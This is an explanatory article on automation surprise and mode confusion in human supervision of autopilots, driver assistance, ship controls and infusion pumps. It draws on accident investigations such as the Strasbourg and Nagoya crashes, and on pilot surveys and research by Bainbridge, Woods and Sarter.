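# Automation surprise and operator oversight in civilian transport, industry and medicine

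## Supervising automated systems: the basic ideas

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator was relying on. Much of the early research was on airline cockpits, but automation surprises also happen in cars, ships, trains, process plants and hospitals. Often the system is working as designed, and the operator misunderstands what it was designed to do.

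Supervisory control is the work of setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and stepping in when needed. People do this when they use an infusion pump, an airliner's autopilot or a car that keeps its own lane and speed.

### From doing to supervising

Before the 1970s, a nurse giving a drug into a vein relied on gravity to drive the fluid and set the drip rate by hand, according to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*. Later, pumps ran at a rate programmed in millilitres per hour. The "smart" pumps that followed compare the programmed dose with a library of limits and alert the user when it falls outside them. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, states in *Infusion Pumps* that a trained user programs the rate and duration through the pump's software. Instead of regulating drops, the nurse now enters numbers, arranges bags and tubing, and checks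 on the result.

The airline pilot's job has changed in the same way. The pilot enters an altitude, a heading or a whole route, and the autopilot moves the controls to follow it. How it does so depends on its mode, the state that determines how it behaves and what an input means. The same dial may set a rate of descent in one mode and an angle of descent in another. Pilots still fly by hand, and *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance to airlines from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, covers manual flying, managing automated systems and monitoring as parts of one job.

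The usual vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car both steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself under limited conditions, but the person in the driver's seat must drive when the feature requests it. At Level 4 the car also drives itself only under limited conditions, but without such requests. A chart for lay readers (SAE International, 2021) puts the dividing line between Levels 2 and 3, because up to and including Level 2 the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals.

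A level describes the role that the designers expect the driver to play, not what the driver is actually doing. In the standard's own example, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Many people now have a role of this kind. According to Chinese government figures reported in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026), the penetration of Level 2 systems in the country's passenger vehicles is 70.5%.

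### What automation has removed

This automation prevents errors, and some of the gains look large. Recent airliners have flight envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits whatever the pilot commands. In Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the generation of aircraft with this protection has a rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 90% lower than the previous generation's. The newer aircraft had made more than 257 million flights by the end of 2023. This is a manufacturer's analysis of its own industry, and the two generations differ in more than this software, so the protection probably explains some of the reduction but may not explain all of it.

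The evidence is less clear for pumps. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, cites one study in which infusion-related drug errors fell by 80%. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* calls the evidence on smart pumps mixed and notes that staff can override the dose limits. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) credits pumps with reducing medication errors but also counts about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps between 2005 and 2009.

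So it is more useful to ask how automation weakens oversight, specifically which errors people now make, or fail to catch, because a machine is doing the work. There is little point in asking whether automation is good or bad for safety in general.

### Surprise, mode confusion, complacency and automation bias

People often confuse four of the terms for these failures, but a single hospital case can show how they differ. It comes from AACN's *IV Infusion in Critical Care*, a guide for members of the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses. Two bags feed one pump. The secondary bag holds an antibiotic, vancomycin, in 250 mL of fluid, and the nurse programs the pump to deliver it over 60 minutes. The pump is then set to switch automatically to the primary bag and deliver 250 mL of saline over 30 minutes, which is twice the rate. After an hour, about 20 mL of antibiotic remains in its bag.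 The pump switches anyway, without anyone touching it, and the last of the vancomycin runs into the patient at the saline rate of 500 mL per hour, which can cause an intense, itchy rash.

Suppose the nurse looks in a minute after the switch, sees antibiotic in the bag and concludes that the pump is still running at the slow rate. This is **mode confusion**, a state of mind in which the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. It may pass undiscovered. If the nurse instead notices a flushed patient, checks the pump and finds it at 500 mL per hour, that event is an **automation surprise**. An operator who has the mode right can also be surprised, for example by a pump the FDA describes with a "key bounce" fault, which sometimes registered a single zero as two.

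**Complacency** means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant. A nurse who never checks the pump at the hour because it has always finished on time is complacent, even on the days when it does finish on time. **Automation bias** means following automated advice, or relying on the absence of an alarm, despite other available evidence to the contrary. A nurse shows this bias if she checks the pump and sees fluid left in the bag, but records the full dose as given because no alarm has sounded.

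A related term, **mode error**, refers to an action that would be right in the mode the operator assumes the system is in but is wrong in the actual mode. For example, a driver makes a mode error by letting go of the wheel in the belief that lane control is on when it has disengaged.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A clearer mode display may resolve mode confusion, but it will not help an operator who does not look at it.

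### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic account of how supervising automation affects people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to remove them from the system, and will automate every task that he or she can work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks, and perhaps little support in doing them.

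Infusion pumps fit this description closely. The common type regulates flow precisely but depends on the nurse to hang one bag well below the other and to open a clamp on the tubing. If the clamp stays shut, the pump draws from the wrong bag and no alarm sounds. AACN describes a patient who missed a full dose of antibiotic before surgery because of a shut clamp, and staff found the error only when the next dose was due. Many hospital rooms also lack the space to hang the bags as the manufacturer requires.

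Bainbridge was most concerned with two of the leftover duties, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires practised manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. Manual skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a novice. This operator will also find it hard to tell whether the output is swinging because of a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. People mostly take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has left them with less.

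Automation also weakens operators' knowledge, because people remember what they use and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who must take over from an automatic system at once has no time to do so. Researchers describe operators as "out of the loop" when they have lost track of the process because automation was running it.

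Bainbridge thought it nearly impossible for people to monitor automated systems well. Citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that engineers install the computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only assess whether the decisions look acceptable, and must do so using the same judgement that the engineers thought inadequate.

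Her final irony, which follows from the rest, is that the most successful systems, those that rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training.

Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, and she sometimes made stronger claims than her evidence supported. The half-hour limit on attention comes from laboratory watch-keeping and may not apply unchanged to two pilots with other things to do. She also called the monitor's task "impossible", although people do manage it some of the time. Her points apply to some operators more than others. A driver who uses lane control on the motorway and drives by hand in town keeps plenty of practice, so that driver's main problem is monitoring.

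Bainbridge's argument about practice has held up, however. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, Barry Strauch judged the problems still unresolved. Strauch, who had retired from the US accident investigation agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, traced her concerns through accidents that happened after she wrote. One of her remedies was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, AOPA, an American pilots' association, was urging pilots in 2026 to use automation to cut their workload but to stay proficient at flying by hand.

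### When surprises are most likely

Bainbridge explained why a supervisor is badly placed to rescue a system in trouble. She had less to offer on when a system in good order will catch its supervisor out. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, took up that problem with evidence from surveys of pilots, incident reports and flight simulator studies. Pilots described the experience to them in questions such as "What is it doing now?" David Woods and Nadine Sarter concluded that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions come together:

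- **The system acts without an immediately preceding command.** An autopilot may change mode because of its internal logic or a sensor reading. This is an indirect mode change, and the pump's switch from antibiotic to saline is another.
- **The operator's mental model has gaps.** A mental model is the operator's own understanding of how the system works and what it will do next. Training often leaves holes in it: some airlines taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to pick up the rest in service. Nurses set a "volume to be infused", which in practice, AACN warns, works as a timer.
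- **Feedback is weak.** The displays give little sign of what the automation is doing and is about to do. Woods and Sarter's chief example is the small mode labels on a pilot's main display, where changes creep in unless somebody stares at them.

Poor knowledge of the automation's logic and a poor display are worse together than either is alone. A pilot who knows the logic thoroughly can anticipate an uncommanded change even with a poor display, and a good display can alert a pilot who does not know the logic. Without either, the crew do not notice that their understanding of what the aircraft is doing has become wrong. They usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, when it passes the point where it should have started down or flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they have less room to recover.

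Woods and Sarter did not estimate how much each condition adds to the risk. Their evidence comes mostly from cockpits, though they saw the same patterns in studies of physicians using computerized equipment in critical care. Applying their list of conditions to cars is a natural extrapolation from that evidence.

### A failure of coordination

Woods and Sarter describe automation surprises as breakdowns in coordination between people and automation. They reject the two common verdicts after an accident of this kind, which are that the operator made an error with a machine that worked as designed, or that there was too much automation. Mode error shows why, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the current mode and a device that treats the same input differently in different modes. They are equally firm that blaming the designer instead of the pilot doesn't help. The idea goes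 back to Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, who treated people and their tools as a single system for the purposes of study.

The diagnosis determines the remedy. If an organisation blames human error, it retrains people and writes more procedures, but the confusing modes remain. If it blames too much automation, it removes equipment and loses the benefits. If it identifies a coordination failure, it can look at how people and the automation interact. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) call for observability, so that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability, so that they can redirect it easily. A system that offers only full automation or full manual control lacks directability, because the person who steps in must take on the whole problem at its worst moment, without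 any help from the automation.

In October 2025 a Changan car with its driving assistance on ran into a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, China, and a family of three died. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the car had not detected the trailer. Official investigators named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. That may well be accurate, but on the coordination view investigators should treat it as a starting point and find out what the driver believed the car could detect, and what on the dashboard or in the advertising had encouraged that belief.

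Most breakdowns in coordination end harmlessly, and Woods and Sarter give much of the credit to operators, who work around awkward automation with their own tricks, local rules and warnings to colleagues. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that human factors engineering treats variability in human performance as a liability, even though few of the field's own solutions would work without that variability.

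The weakness of the coordination view is that it fits nearly every accident, since every accident has several contributors, and it does not show which repair is worth the money. Woods and Sarter noted that in practice trainers want a simpler design, designers want better training or more accommodating air traffic control, and each group can argue that someone else should pay because the whole system would benefit.

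## How changes of mode lead operators to the wrong action

Mode error is easier to describe exactly than the other ways people and automation lose coordination, because an engineer can write out any system with modes as a set of states and rules for moving between them. A keyboard, for example, has two such states, caps lock on and caps lock off. One key switches between them, and the letter keys type capitals in the first state and lowercase in the second.

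In 2004, Boeing researchers estimated that the typical airliner had about 25 autopilot modes for thrust, direction and vertical path, according to *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). Pilots do not remember all the rules for these modes, and mostly do not need to. A pilot might rely on a simple rule such as "the aircraft will level off at the altitude I set", which works as long as it predicts the same thing as the real rules. Trouble starts when an event makes the two predictions differ, and nothing may look wrong at that moment.

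### Ways into the wrong mode

Sometimes a person selects the wrong mode by accident. An American captain reported in February 2007 that the first officer of a DC-9 was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into climb. Light turbulence hid the slow climb, and the crew noticed only when an alert sounded 250 feet above their assigned level.

Indirect mode changes can happen without such a slip. Later that year, the captain of a Boeing 737 reported that the autopilot was turning the aircraft onto a heading he had selected when the aircraft hit another's wake. The disturbance switched the autopilot to a mode that no longer turned toward that heading. Neither pilot noticed, and they were about 70 degrees off course before air traffic control corrected them. Rosenkrans took both reports from NASA's confidential reporting system, which collects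 vivid cases but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

In many cars, the lane-keeping function may switch off when the road markings fade, while the cruise control keeps holding the speed. A driver who thinks of the two as one system can take the steady speed as a sign that the car is still steering.

An operator can also take an action that would be right in one mode but has a different effect in the current one. In January 2015 the crew of the supply vessel Red7 Alliance moved the thruster levers in a way that did not suit the current mode. The ship accelerated into a lock gate on the Kiel Canal when it should have been stopping.

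### Strasbourg: one number with two meanings

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The fullest account is the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

On the A320, pilots could set the autopilot's descent as either a flight path angle, in degrees below the horizontal, or a vertical speed, in feet per minute. A button in the middle of the panel switched between the two modes, and a single knob further to the right set the number for both. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "33", without its last two digits.

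The captain had briefed a descent at 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 15,190 feet per minute, so at that angle it should descend about 880 feet per minute (15,190 × tan 3.3°, or about 0.058). With the same two digits in the window and the autopilot in vertical speed mode, it descends 3,300 feet per minute, nearly four times as fast.

The aircraft began its descent 11.2 nautical miles from the Strasbourg radio beacon, as the procedure required. Its descent rate passed 1,000 feet per minute after about 15 seconds and settled at 3,300 feet per minute. Less than a minute after leaving 5,000 feet, it hit a mountain at 2,620 feet. It would normally have been at 4,300 feet at that point, according to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary by the RVS research group at Bielefeld University.

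No recorder had stored the autopilot's mode, so the investigators worked it out from the aircraft's movements. They simulated the last turn and the descent in both modes. In angle mode, even the steepest angle the panel accepted, 9.9 degrees, produced only about 3,050 feet per minute, less than the recorded rate. The autopilot also begins to ease the nose up as it nears its target. In the recording, this happened at about 2,250 feet per minute, which matched the simulation of vertical speed mode. In angle mode it would have happened earlier, at about 1,965. The aircraft was therefore almost certainly in vertical speed mode.

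What the captain believed is much less certain, since he said nothing about the mode on the cockpit recording. The Commission of Investigation could not establish any one scenario and kept three:

- The captain thought he was in angle mode. He had forgotten to press the mode button, or had pressed an identical button beside the knob that switches the altitude reading between feet and metres. The commission rated this "quite probable".
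- The captain meant to stay in vertical speed mode but dialled in "33" because it was the number from his briefing. The commission rated this "quite probable" as well.
- The panel was faulty, and either the mode button did not work or the autopilot received a different number from the one he had set. The commission rated this "not very probable".

Only the first hypothesis involves mode confusion. In the second, the captain had the right mode but the wrong number. This distinction tends to be missing from retellings. For example, Rosenkrans quotes a website on cockpit automation that presents the wording of the first hypothesis as the report's finding.

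The commission estimated from incident reports that about once in 100,000 flying hours, A320 crews forgot the mode or pressed the wrong button and failed to notice for some time. Investigators knew of only one panel that had corrupted a pilot's setting in 1.4 million hours of A320 flying. These figures suggest that human error was more likely than a fault, but they do not help much in choosing between the first two hypotheses.

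All three hypotheses leave the same puzzle, which is why neither pilot noticed the descent. The cues were there, but most of them were weak:

- The panel showed the mode in letters about a third of the height of the numbers.
- The main flight display drew a box around a new mode label for ten seconds. A pilot could read the label only by looking within about two degrees of it.
- The main display did not show the selected rate or angle at all, although Airbus taught pilots to make a selection on the panel and then check it on that display.
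- The vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute. Beyond that, the pilots had to read an amber two-digit number.
- The guidance bars, which show whether the aircraft is following the autopilot's commands, stayed centred. It was following them perfectly.

The crew were also concentrating on getting back to the right track after turning too tightly onto the approach. Both were new to the A320, the captain with 162 hours on it and the co-pilot with 61. The captain did notice that the speed was rising and extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, but he apparently did not ask what was causing the increase.

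The commission thought the panel's layout made confusion more likely, especially for new crews, but it could not show that the layout had caused the error on this flight. That conclusion seems right. The panel still needs changing, whether or not it caused this accident, because a single missed button press can turn a routine descent into a dangerous one.

### An indirect change at Bangalore

Another A320 had crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Sarter and Woods trace this accident to a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft holds its speed by lowering its nose. In this mode the autopilot ignores altitude limits the crew programmed earlier.

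A pilot can select open descent deliberately by setting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. Setting a lower altitude without pulling the knob normally changes only the target altitude. But if the aircraft is within 200 feet of the old target, it also activates open descent, because the autopilot has already started to level off. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to its old target. If so, he would have activated open descent while expecting to change only the target altitude.

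The pilot's cue was a change in the mode labels, at a moment when he had no reason to look at them. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. The account of what the pilot knew is a reconstruction, but the aircraft does follow this rule. It is hard to think of a rule more likely to mislead a pilot, because the same turn of the same knob has different results depending on a distance the pilot may not be tracking.

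### Nagoya: knowing the mode but not the way out

A China Airlines Airbus A300-600R crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. Seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to a letter from the NTSB (1994) to the US regulator. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a short FAA case summary, describes the events leading up to the loss of control.

The co-pilot was flying by hand and intended to land. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles, which put the aircraft into go-around mode, used to abandon a landing and climb away. There were good cues that the mode had changed, as the engines surged, the aircraft rose above its approach path and the mode label changed. The captain noticed, and on the cockpit recording he told the co-pilot that he had triggered the lever and should disengage it.

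The co-pilot pushed the control column forward to get back down to the path. Then the crew engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and so set to climb. The column moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, to push the nose down. The autopilot countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface that carries the elevators, to push the nose up, and it compensated more as the co-pilot pushed harder.

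The crew's actions make sense if they believed that pushing firmly on the column would lower the nose, as it does in ordinary manual flight. The stabiliser's position and the unusual force needed on the column were cues that it would not. By the time the captain took over, the stabiliser was close to its nose-up limit. When thrust increased again, the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and fell.

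This was only partly a case of mode confusion, because the crew knew about the go-around mode. They did not know how to leave it, or what the autopilot would do while they worked against it, and a bigger label would not have given them this information. FlightGlobal reported that the Japanese investigators criticised the design of the flight control system as well as the pilots' errors and the airline's training.

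There were grounds for criticising the design, because a similar accident had nearly happened before. In February 1991, the crew of an Interflug Airbus A310 over Moscow made control inputs that opposed the autopilot's, and the aircraft stalled four times before they regained control. Airbus later offered a modification that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode by pushing firmly on the column. It recommended the change but did not make it mandatory, and China Airlines planned to install it the next time the flight control computers needed repair.

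### Asiana 214: the autothrottle that stopped holding speed

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit the sea wall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The accident involved a longer sequence of modes than the one at Nagoya, and each step in the sequence made sense as engineering.

The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying selected flight level change mode to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the autopilot began a climb. The cues to this were the mode label and the rising thrust.

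The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Because the aircraft was in flight level change mode, overriding the levers by hand switched the autothrottle to hold mode, which leaves the levers wherever the pilot has put them. The pilot believed that the autothrottle would still control the speed, as it did in most of the modes he used. The cues that it was not doing so were the word "HOLD" on the mode display, the levers at idle and the airspeed, which fell from a target of 137 knots to little more than 100. The crew understood the problem only in the last seconds.

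The NTSB found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot had made a mode error more likely, but it also faulted the crew's monitoring. Both findings are fair. Monitoring airspeed is a basic part of flying, and a pilot doesn't need to understand the modes to see that it is 30 knots low. But pilots check a reading less often when they think a machine is controlling it, and this crew was wrong about which machine was controlling the airspeed.

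One automatic system changing another's mode had caused trouble before. In 1979 a DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg. According to the NTSB's report, which Rosenkrans quotes, the captain may have pulled the knob he was using to set the speed. That would have changed the autothrottle's mode and, as a side effect, switched the autopilot from holding airspeed to holding a rate of climb. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold that rate after the engines could no longer provide enough thrust for it.

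### Hospitals and ships

Modes cause similar problems for people with much simpler equipment and much less training. In 1996 Jodi Obradovich and David Woods published a study of an infusion device that women with high-risk pregnancies used at home to hold off premature labour. They found that its design was prone to mode errors, with arbitrary key sequences and poor feedback about the device's state, and that nurses had devised their own workarounds. Woods and Sarter cite the study as part of their evidence from medicine, but it covers the design of one device and does not measure how many patients were harmed.

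On ships, mode confusion is often about who or what has control. In October 2024 the New Zealand navy's survey ship Manawanui ran aground on a reef off Samoa and sank the next day. An official inquiry concluded that the bridge crew had not realised the autopilot was on. In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. Its crew had just transferred control of the steering and engines between stations on the bridge, and not everyone there understood who now controlled the steering and who controlled the engines.

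Sarter and Woods warned in 1993 about systems that take commands from several people. Each person needs to know what the others have done, because the effect of the next input may depend on it.

### Searching for disagreements by computer

Because modes are states with rules, a computer can check a system for possible mode confusion before anyone operates it. The method needs a model of the machine that lists its states, the events that can happen and the state that follows each event. It also needs a model of the operator's belief, built the same way but usually with far fewer states. The analyst then specifies which belief would be accurate for each machine state.

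Let *s* be the state of the machine, *b* the operator's belief and *h*(*s*) the accurate belief when the machine is in state *s*. At the start, *b* = *h*(*s*). A program called a model checker feeds the same events to the models of the machine and the operator. It works through every combination of *s* and *b* that the models can reach, searching for any sequence of events after which *b* ≠ *h*(*s*).

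John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used an incident from a flight simulator to show how this happens. The crew of an MD-88 airliner had set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet, but the aircraft climbed past that altitude. A simplified version of the autopilot's logic reproduces the fault. Setting an altitude "arms" the autopilot to capture it. Close to that altitude, the autopilot switches to a capture mode by itself, and the arming ends.

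| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sets 5,000 feet and a rate of climb | Climbing, capture armed | It will level off |
| Aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Capturing, nothing armed | It will level off |
| Pilot adjusts the rate of climb | Climbing, nothing armed | It will level off |

In the last row, the autopilot has left capture mode to follow the new rate of climb, and it no longer has an altitude to stop at. If the pilot had made the same adjustment a few seconds earlier, the capture would still have been armed and the aircraft would have levelled off. A pilot may make this adjustment without harm on hundreds of flights and come to believe that it is safe.

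Once the search has found the sequence, a designer can change a rule and run the search again. For instance, the autopilot could stay armed, or the display could clearly warn that the altitude target has gone.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann added a third element, a specification of the task. An operator needs to distinguish between the machine's internal states only where the difference matters for the task. Degani and Heymann group the states accordingly, then check whether someone who knows only what is in the manual and on the display can always tell which group the machine is in and which it will enter next. If not, the manual or the display is at fault, and the operator cannot make up for it by being more careful. This check is useful because it separates information the operator missed from information the operator never had.

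Researchers have also analyzed larger systems this way. A team from NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics company Rockwell Collins applied model checking and theorem proving, which establishes properties by mathematical proof, to a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet. Rosenkrans reports that by 2003, although the analysis was only partial, the team had found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects and missing feedback about the current mode.

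The main limitation is the model of the operator. The analyst has to guess what pilots believe, and those beliefs vary from pilot to pilot. The modelled operator also applies these beliefs without lapses. Under the first hypothesis about Strasbourg, for example, a captain who understood the A320 perfectly could still have forgotten to press the button. An analyst can allow for this by letting the modelled operator miss events, but then almost every mode becomes a possible source of confusion and the results are no longer informative. The search also does not estimate how often a sequence will occur or how much harm it will do. It is good at finding rules that mislead operators but poor at finding slips, so trials with real operators are still needed even when the search finds no problems.

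### Whether pilots look at mode displays

The standard defence against mode confusion is a label that shows the current mode, but the evidence that this is enough is weak. Boeing research quoted by Rosenkrans found that 30–40 percent of mode changes went undetected even though a green box appeared around each new label. In a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers introduced vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The labels changed as normal, but 11 of the 12 pilots still strayed well away from the intended flight path. Because the sample was small and the researchers had contrived the mode changes, the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often.

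Eye tracking helps to explain these results. In a simulator study of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens found that the pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check the label after choosing a mode themselves, and often missed changes that the automation made. Some looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

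So there are at least two problems, not looking and not understanding. A more conspicuous label addresses only the first, and may not do that very well. Advice accompanying the US rules on flight guidance systems that took effect in 2006 suggested briefly drawing attention to a newly engaged mode, for example with a box or flashing for ten seconds, but the A320 at Strasbourg already had a ten-second box.

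Sarter and Woods suggested using sound or touch, because a pilot's eyes are usually busy. They also proposed a display showing what the automation had been doing and what it was about to do, but acknowledged that research had barely begun to support such practical advice. The 2006 guidance recommends sounds in some cases, such as when the autopilot is nearing the limit of what it can correct. However, if a sound accompanied every change of mode, pilots would stop listening.

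Airlines have tried to address the problem with procedures. The US airlines' trade association advised pilots to scan the labels deliberately, not just to confirm their own selections, because so many changes happen without pilot action. Many airlines also have pilots call out each change. But pilots may skip a procedure at the busiest point of a flight, and the Strasbourg crew did not make the callouts they were supposed to make.

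### Clearer controls, blocked transitions and fewer modes

Changing the controls addresses the cause more directly. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the Strasbourg commission asked for the A320's panel to show rates and angles in forms that pilots could not confuse, and for the main flight display to show the selected value. Airbus has since changed the interface, according to Flight International. A rate displayed as 3,300 no longer looks like an angle of 3.3, so a pilot who has forgotten to change modes has a chance of noticing the mistake.

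Separate knobs for angle and rate would remove the double meaning altogether, but they would take up more space on a crowded panel and give pilots another pair of knobs to mix up. The 2006 rules came with a list of past confusions for manufacturers to design against. Pilots had mixed up the speed and heading knobs because these did not differ enough in shape and position, and had entered wrong targets on single switches that set several kinds of value.

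A designer can also block a dangerous transition or make it harmless. The A320 had such a protection in 1992. When a pilot switched between angle and vertical speed with the autopilot already descending, the system took the aircraft's current angle or rate as the new target, so a number from the old mode could not carry over into the new one. This did not help at Strasbourg because nobody switched modes during the descent. The A300 modification worked on the same principle, making the autopilot disconnect when a pilot opposed it. A US government and industry safety team proposed a milder protection for new aircraft, an alert when the chosen mode conflicts with the aircraft's speed and height.

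Every protection against unwanted mode changes adds a rule that pilots have to know. Analysts at NASA and Rockwell Collins counted ignored inputs among the flaws they found, yet some protections work by ignoring inputs. When a protection blocks a mode change, the display needs to show the reason, or the pilot will be left wondering why nothing happened.

The most thorough remedy is to have fewer modes. Sarter and Woods recommended this but understood that manufacturers resist it because customers want different functions and the most efficient way to fly varies with the circumstances. Boeing researchers designed a flight guidance system from scratch with only seven modes, covering everything from taxiing to landing. Its labels describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "climb" or "left turn", so pilots do not have to remember the rules behind an abbreviation. When Rosenkrans wrote about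 the system in 2008, Boeing was presenting the design at conferences and testing prototypes, and there was no evidence from airline service on whether pilots made fewer mistakes with it.

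## How often operators are surprised, and what they misunderstand

Accidents such as those at Strasbourg and Nagoya show that misunderstanding the autopilot can be fatal, but they don't show how common such misunderstandings are, because most are never investigated. To find out what happens on ordinary flights, researchers have mostly asked pilots.

### Surprises on ordinary flights

The most useful estimate of frequency, about three surprises per pilot per year, comes from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots in *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017). *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports that the same questionnaire asked pilots to describe the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one in every 110 flights.

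Most of the surprises did not matter much. In 90% of cases the aircraft never entered an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. One pilot described programming a new approach while already on the approach, after which the aircraft could turn back towards the starting point. The pilot knew why it did this and was surprised for only a fraction of a second.

If one surprise in ten is more serious than that, a pilot will have one worth reporting about every three years. De Boer and Hurts put the interval at one to three years. At one every three years per pilot, an airline with 1,000 pilots would have about 300 such events a year, a few of which may become accidents. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 18 accidents in which pilots lost control of the aircraft.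 Confusion about the automation, or lack of awareness of it, contributed to 14 of them.

The figure of three a year relies on the memories of volunteers, who may have had more surprises than their colleagues or found the subject more interesting. *Automation Surprise*, a news item that shares de Boer and Hurts' title, reports that Joris Field surveyed 145 airline pilots and found an average of two mode confusions per pilot per year. The two surveys did not count quite the same thing, but their results are similar enough that a true figure of 30 a year, or one in ten years, seems unlikely.

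These rates are for airline pilots, and there is no sound way to convert them into rates for drivers, ships' officers or nurses. Pilots train on a specific type of aircraft, usually have a colleague beside them, and know enough about modes to recognise an automation surprise when they have one. The FDA's count of adverse events with infusion pumps is not comparable either, since it includes equipment failures and leaves out unreported surprises.

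### What catches pilots out

An older survey by Sarter and Woods has less data on how often pilots are surprised but much more on why. They sent questionnaires to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes or features of the flight management system they did not understand. This system is a computer that can fly the aircraft along a route the pilots enter.

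The response rate was 15%, so these percentages could be far from the true figures for the airline as a whole. Earl Wiener's earlier research on Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft found that about 55% were still surprised by the automation, but only about 20% did not understand all the modes.

Sarter and Woods also asked for descriptions of specific incidents, and three kinds of problem dominated:

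- **Vertical navigation**, the function that calculates a path for climbing or descending and then flies it, accounted for about 60 reports. Pilots often could not picture the path it had calculated, so they could not tell whether the aircraft was doing the right thing.
- **Data entry** accounted for 54. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, and an altitude limit typed in the correct format for one version was invalid in another.
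- **Uncommanded mode changes** accounted for 28. Most often, the autopilot gave up the vertical speed the pilot had selected in order to protect the airspeed, and the rate of climb or descent changed dramatically.

One of the vertical navigation incidents shows how small the initial mistake can be. Air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not update the cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. The pilots eventually worked out the reason and started the descent. The computer then flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum permitted speed.

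In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) analysed 234 surprises that US airline crews had reported to NASA's confidential system in 2012. More than half happened during arrival and approach, and only 13% in cruise. Trippe and Mauro identified the trigger in 213 cases, and in 140 of these (66%) it was a pilot mistake in operating the automation.

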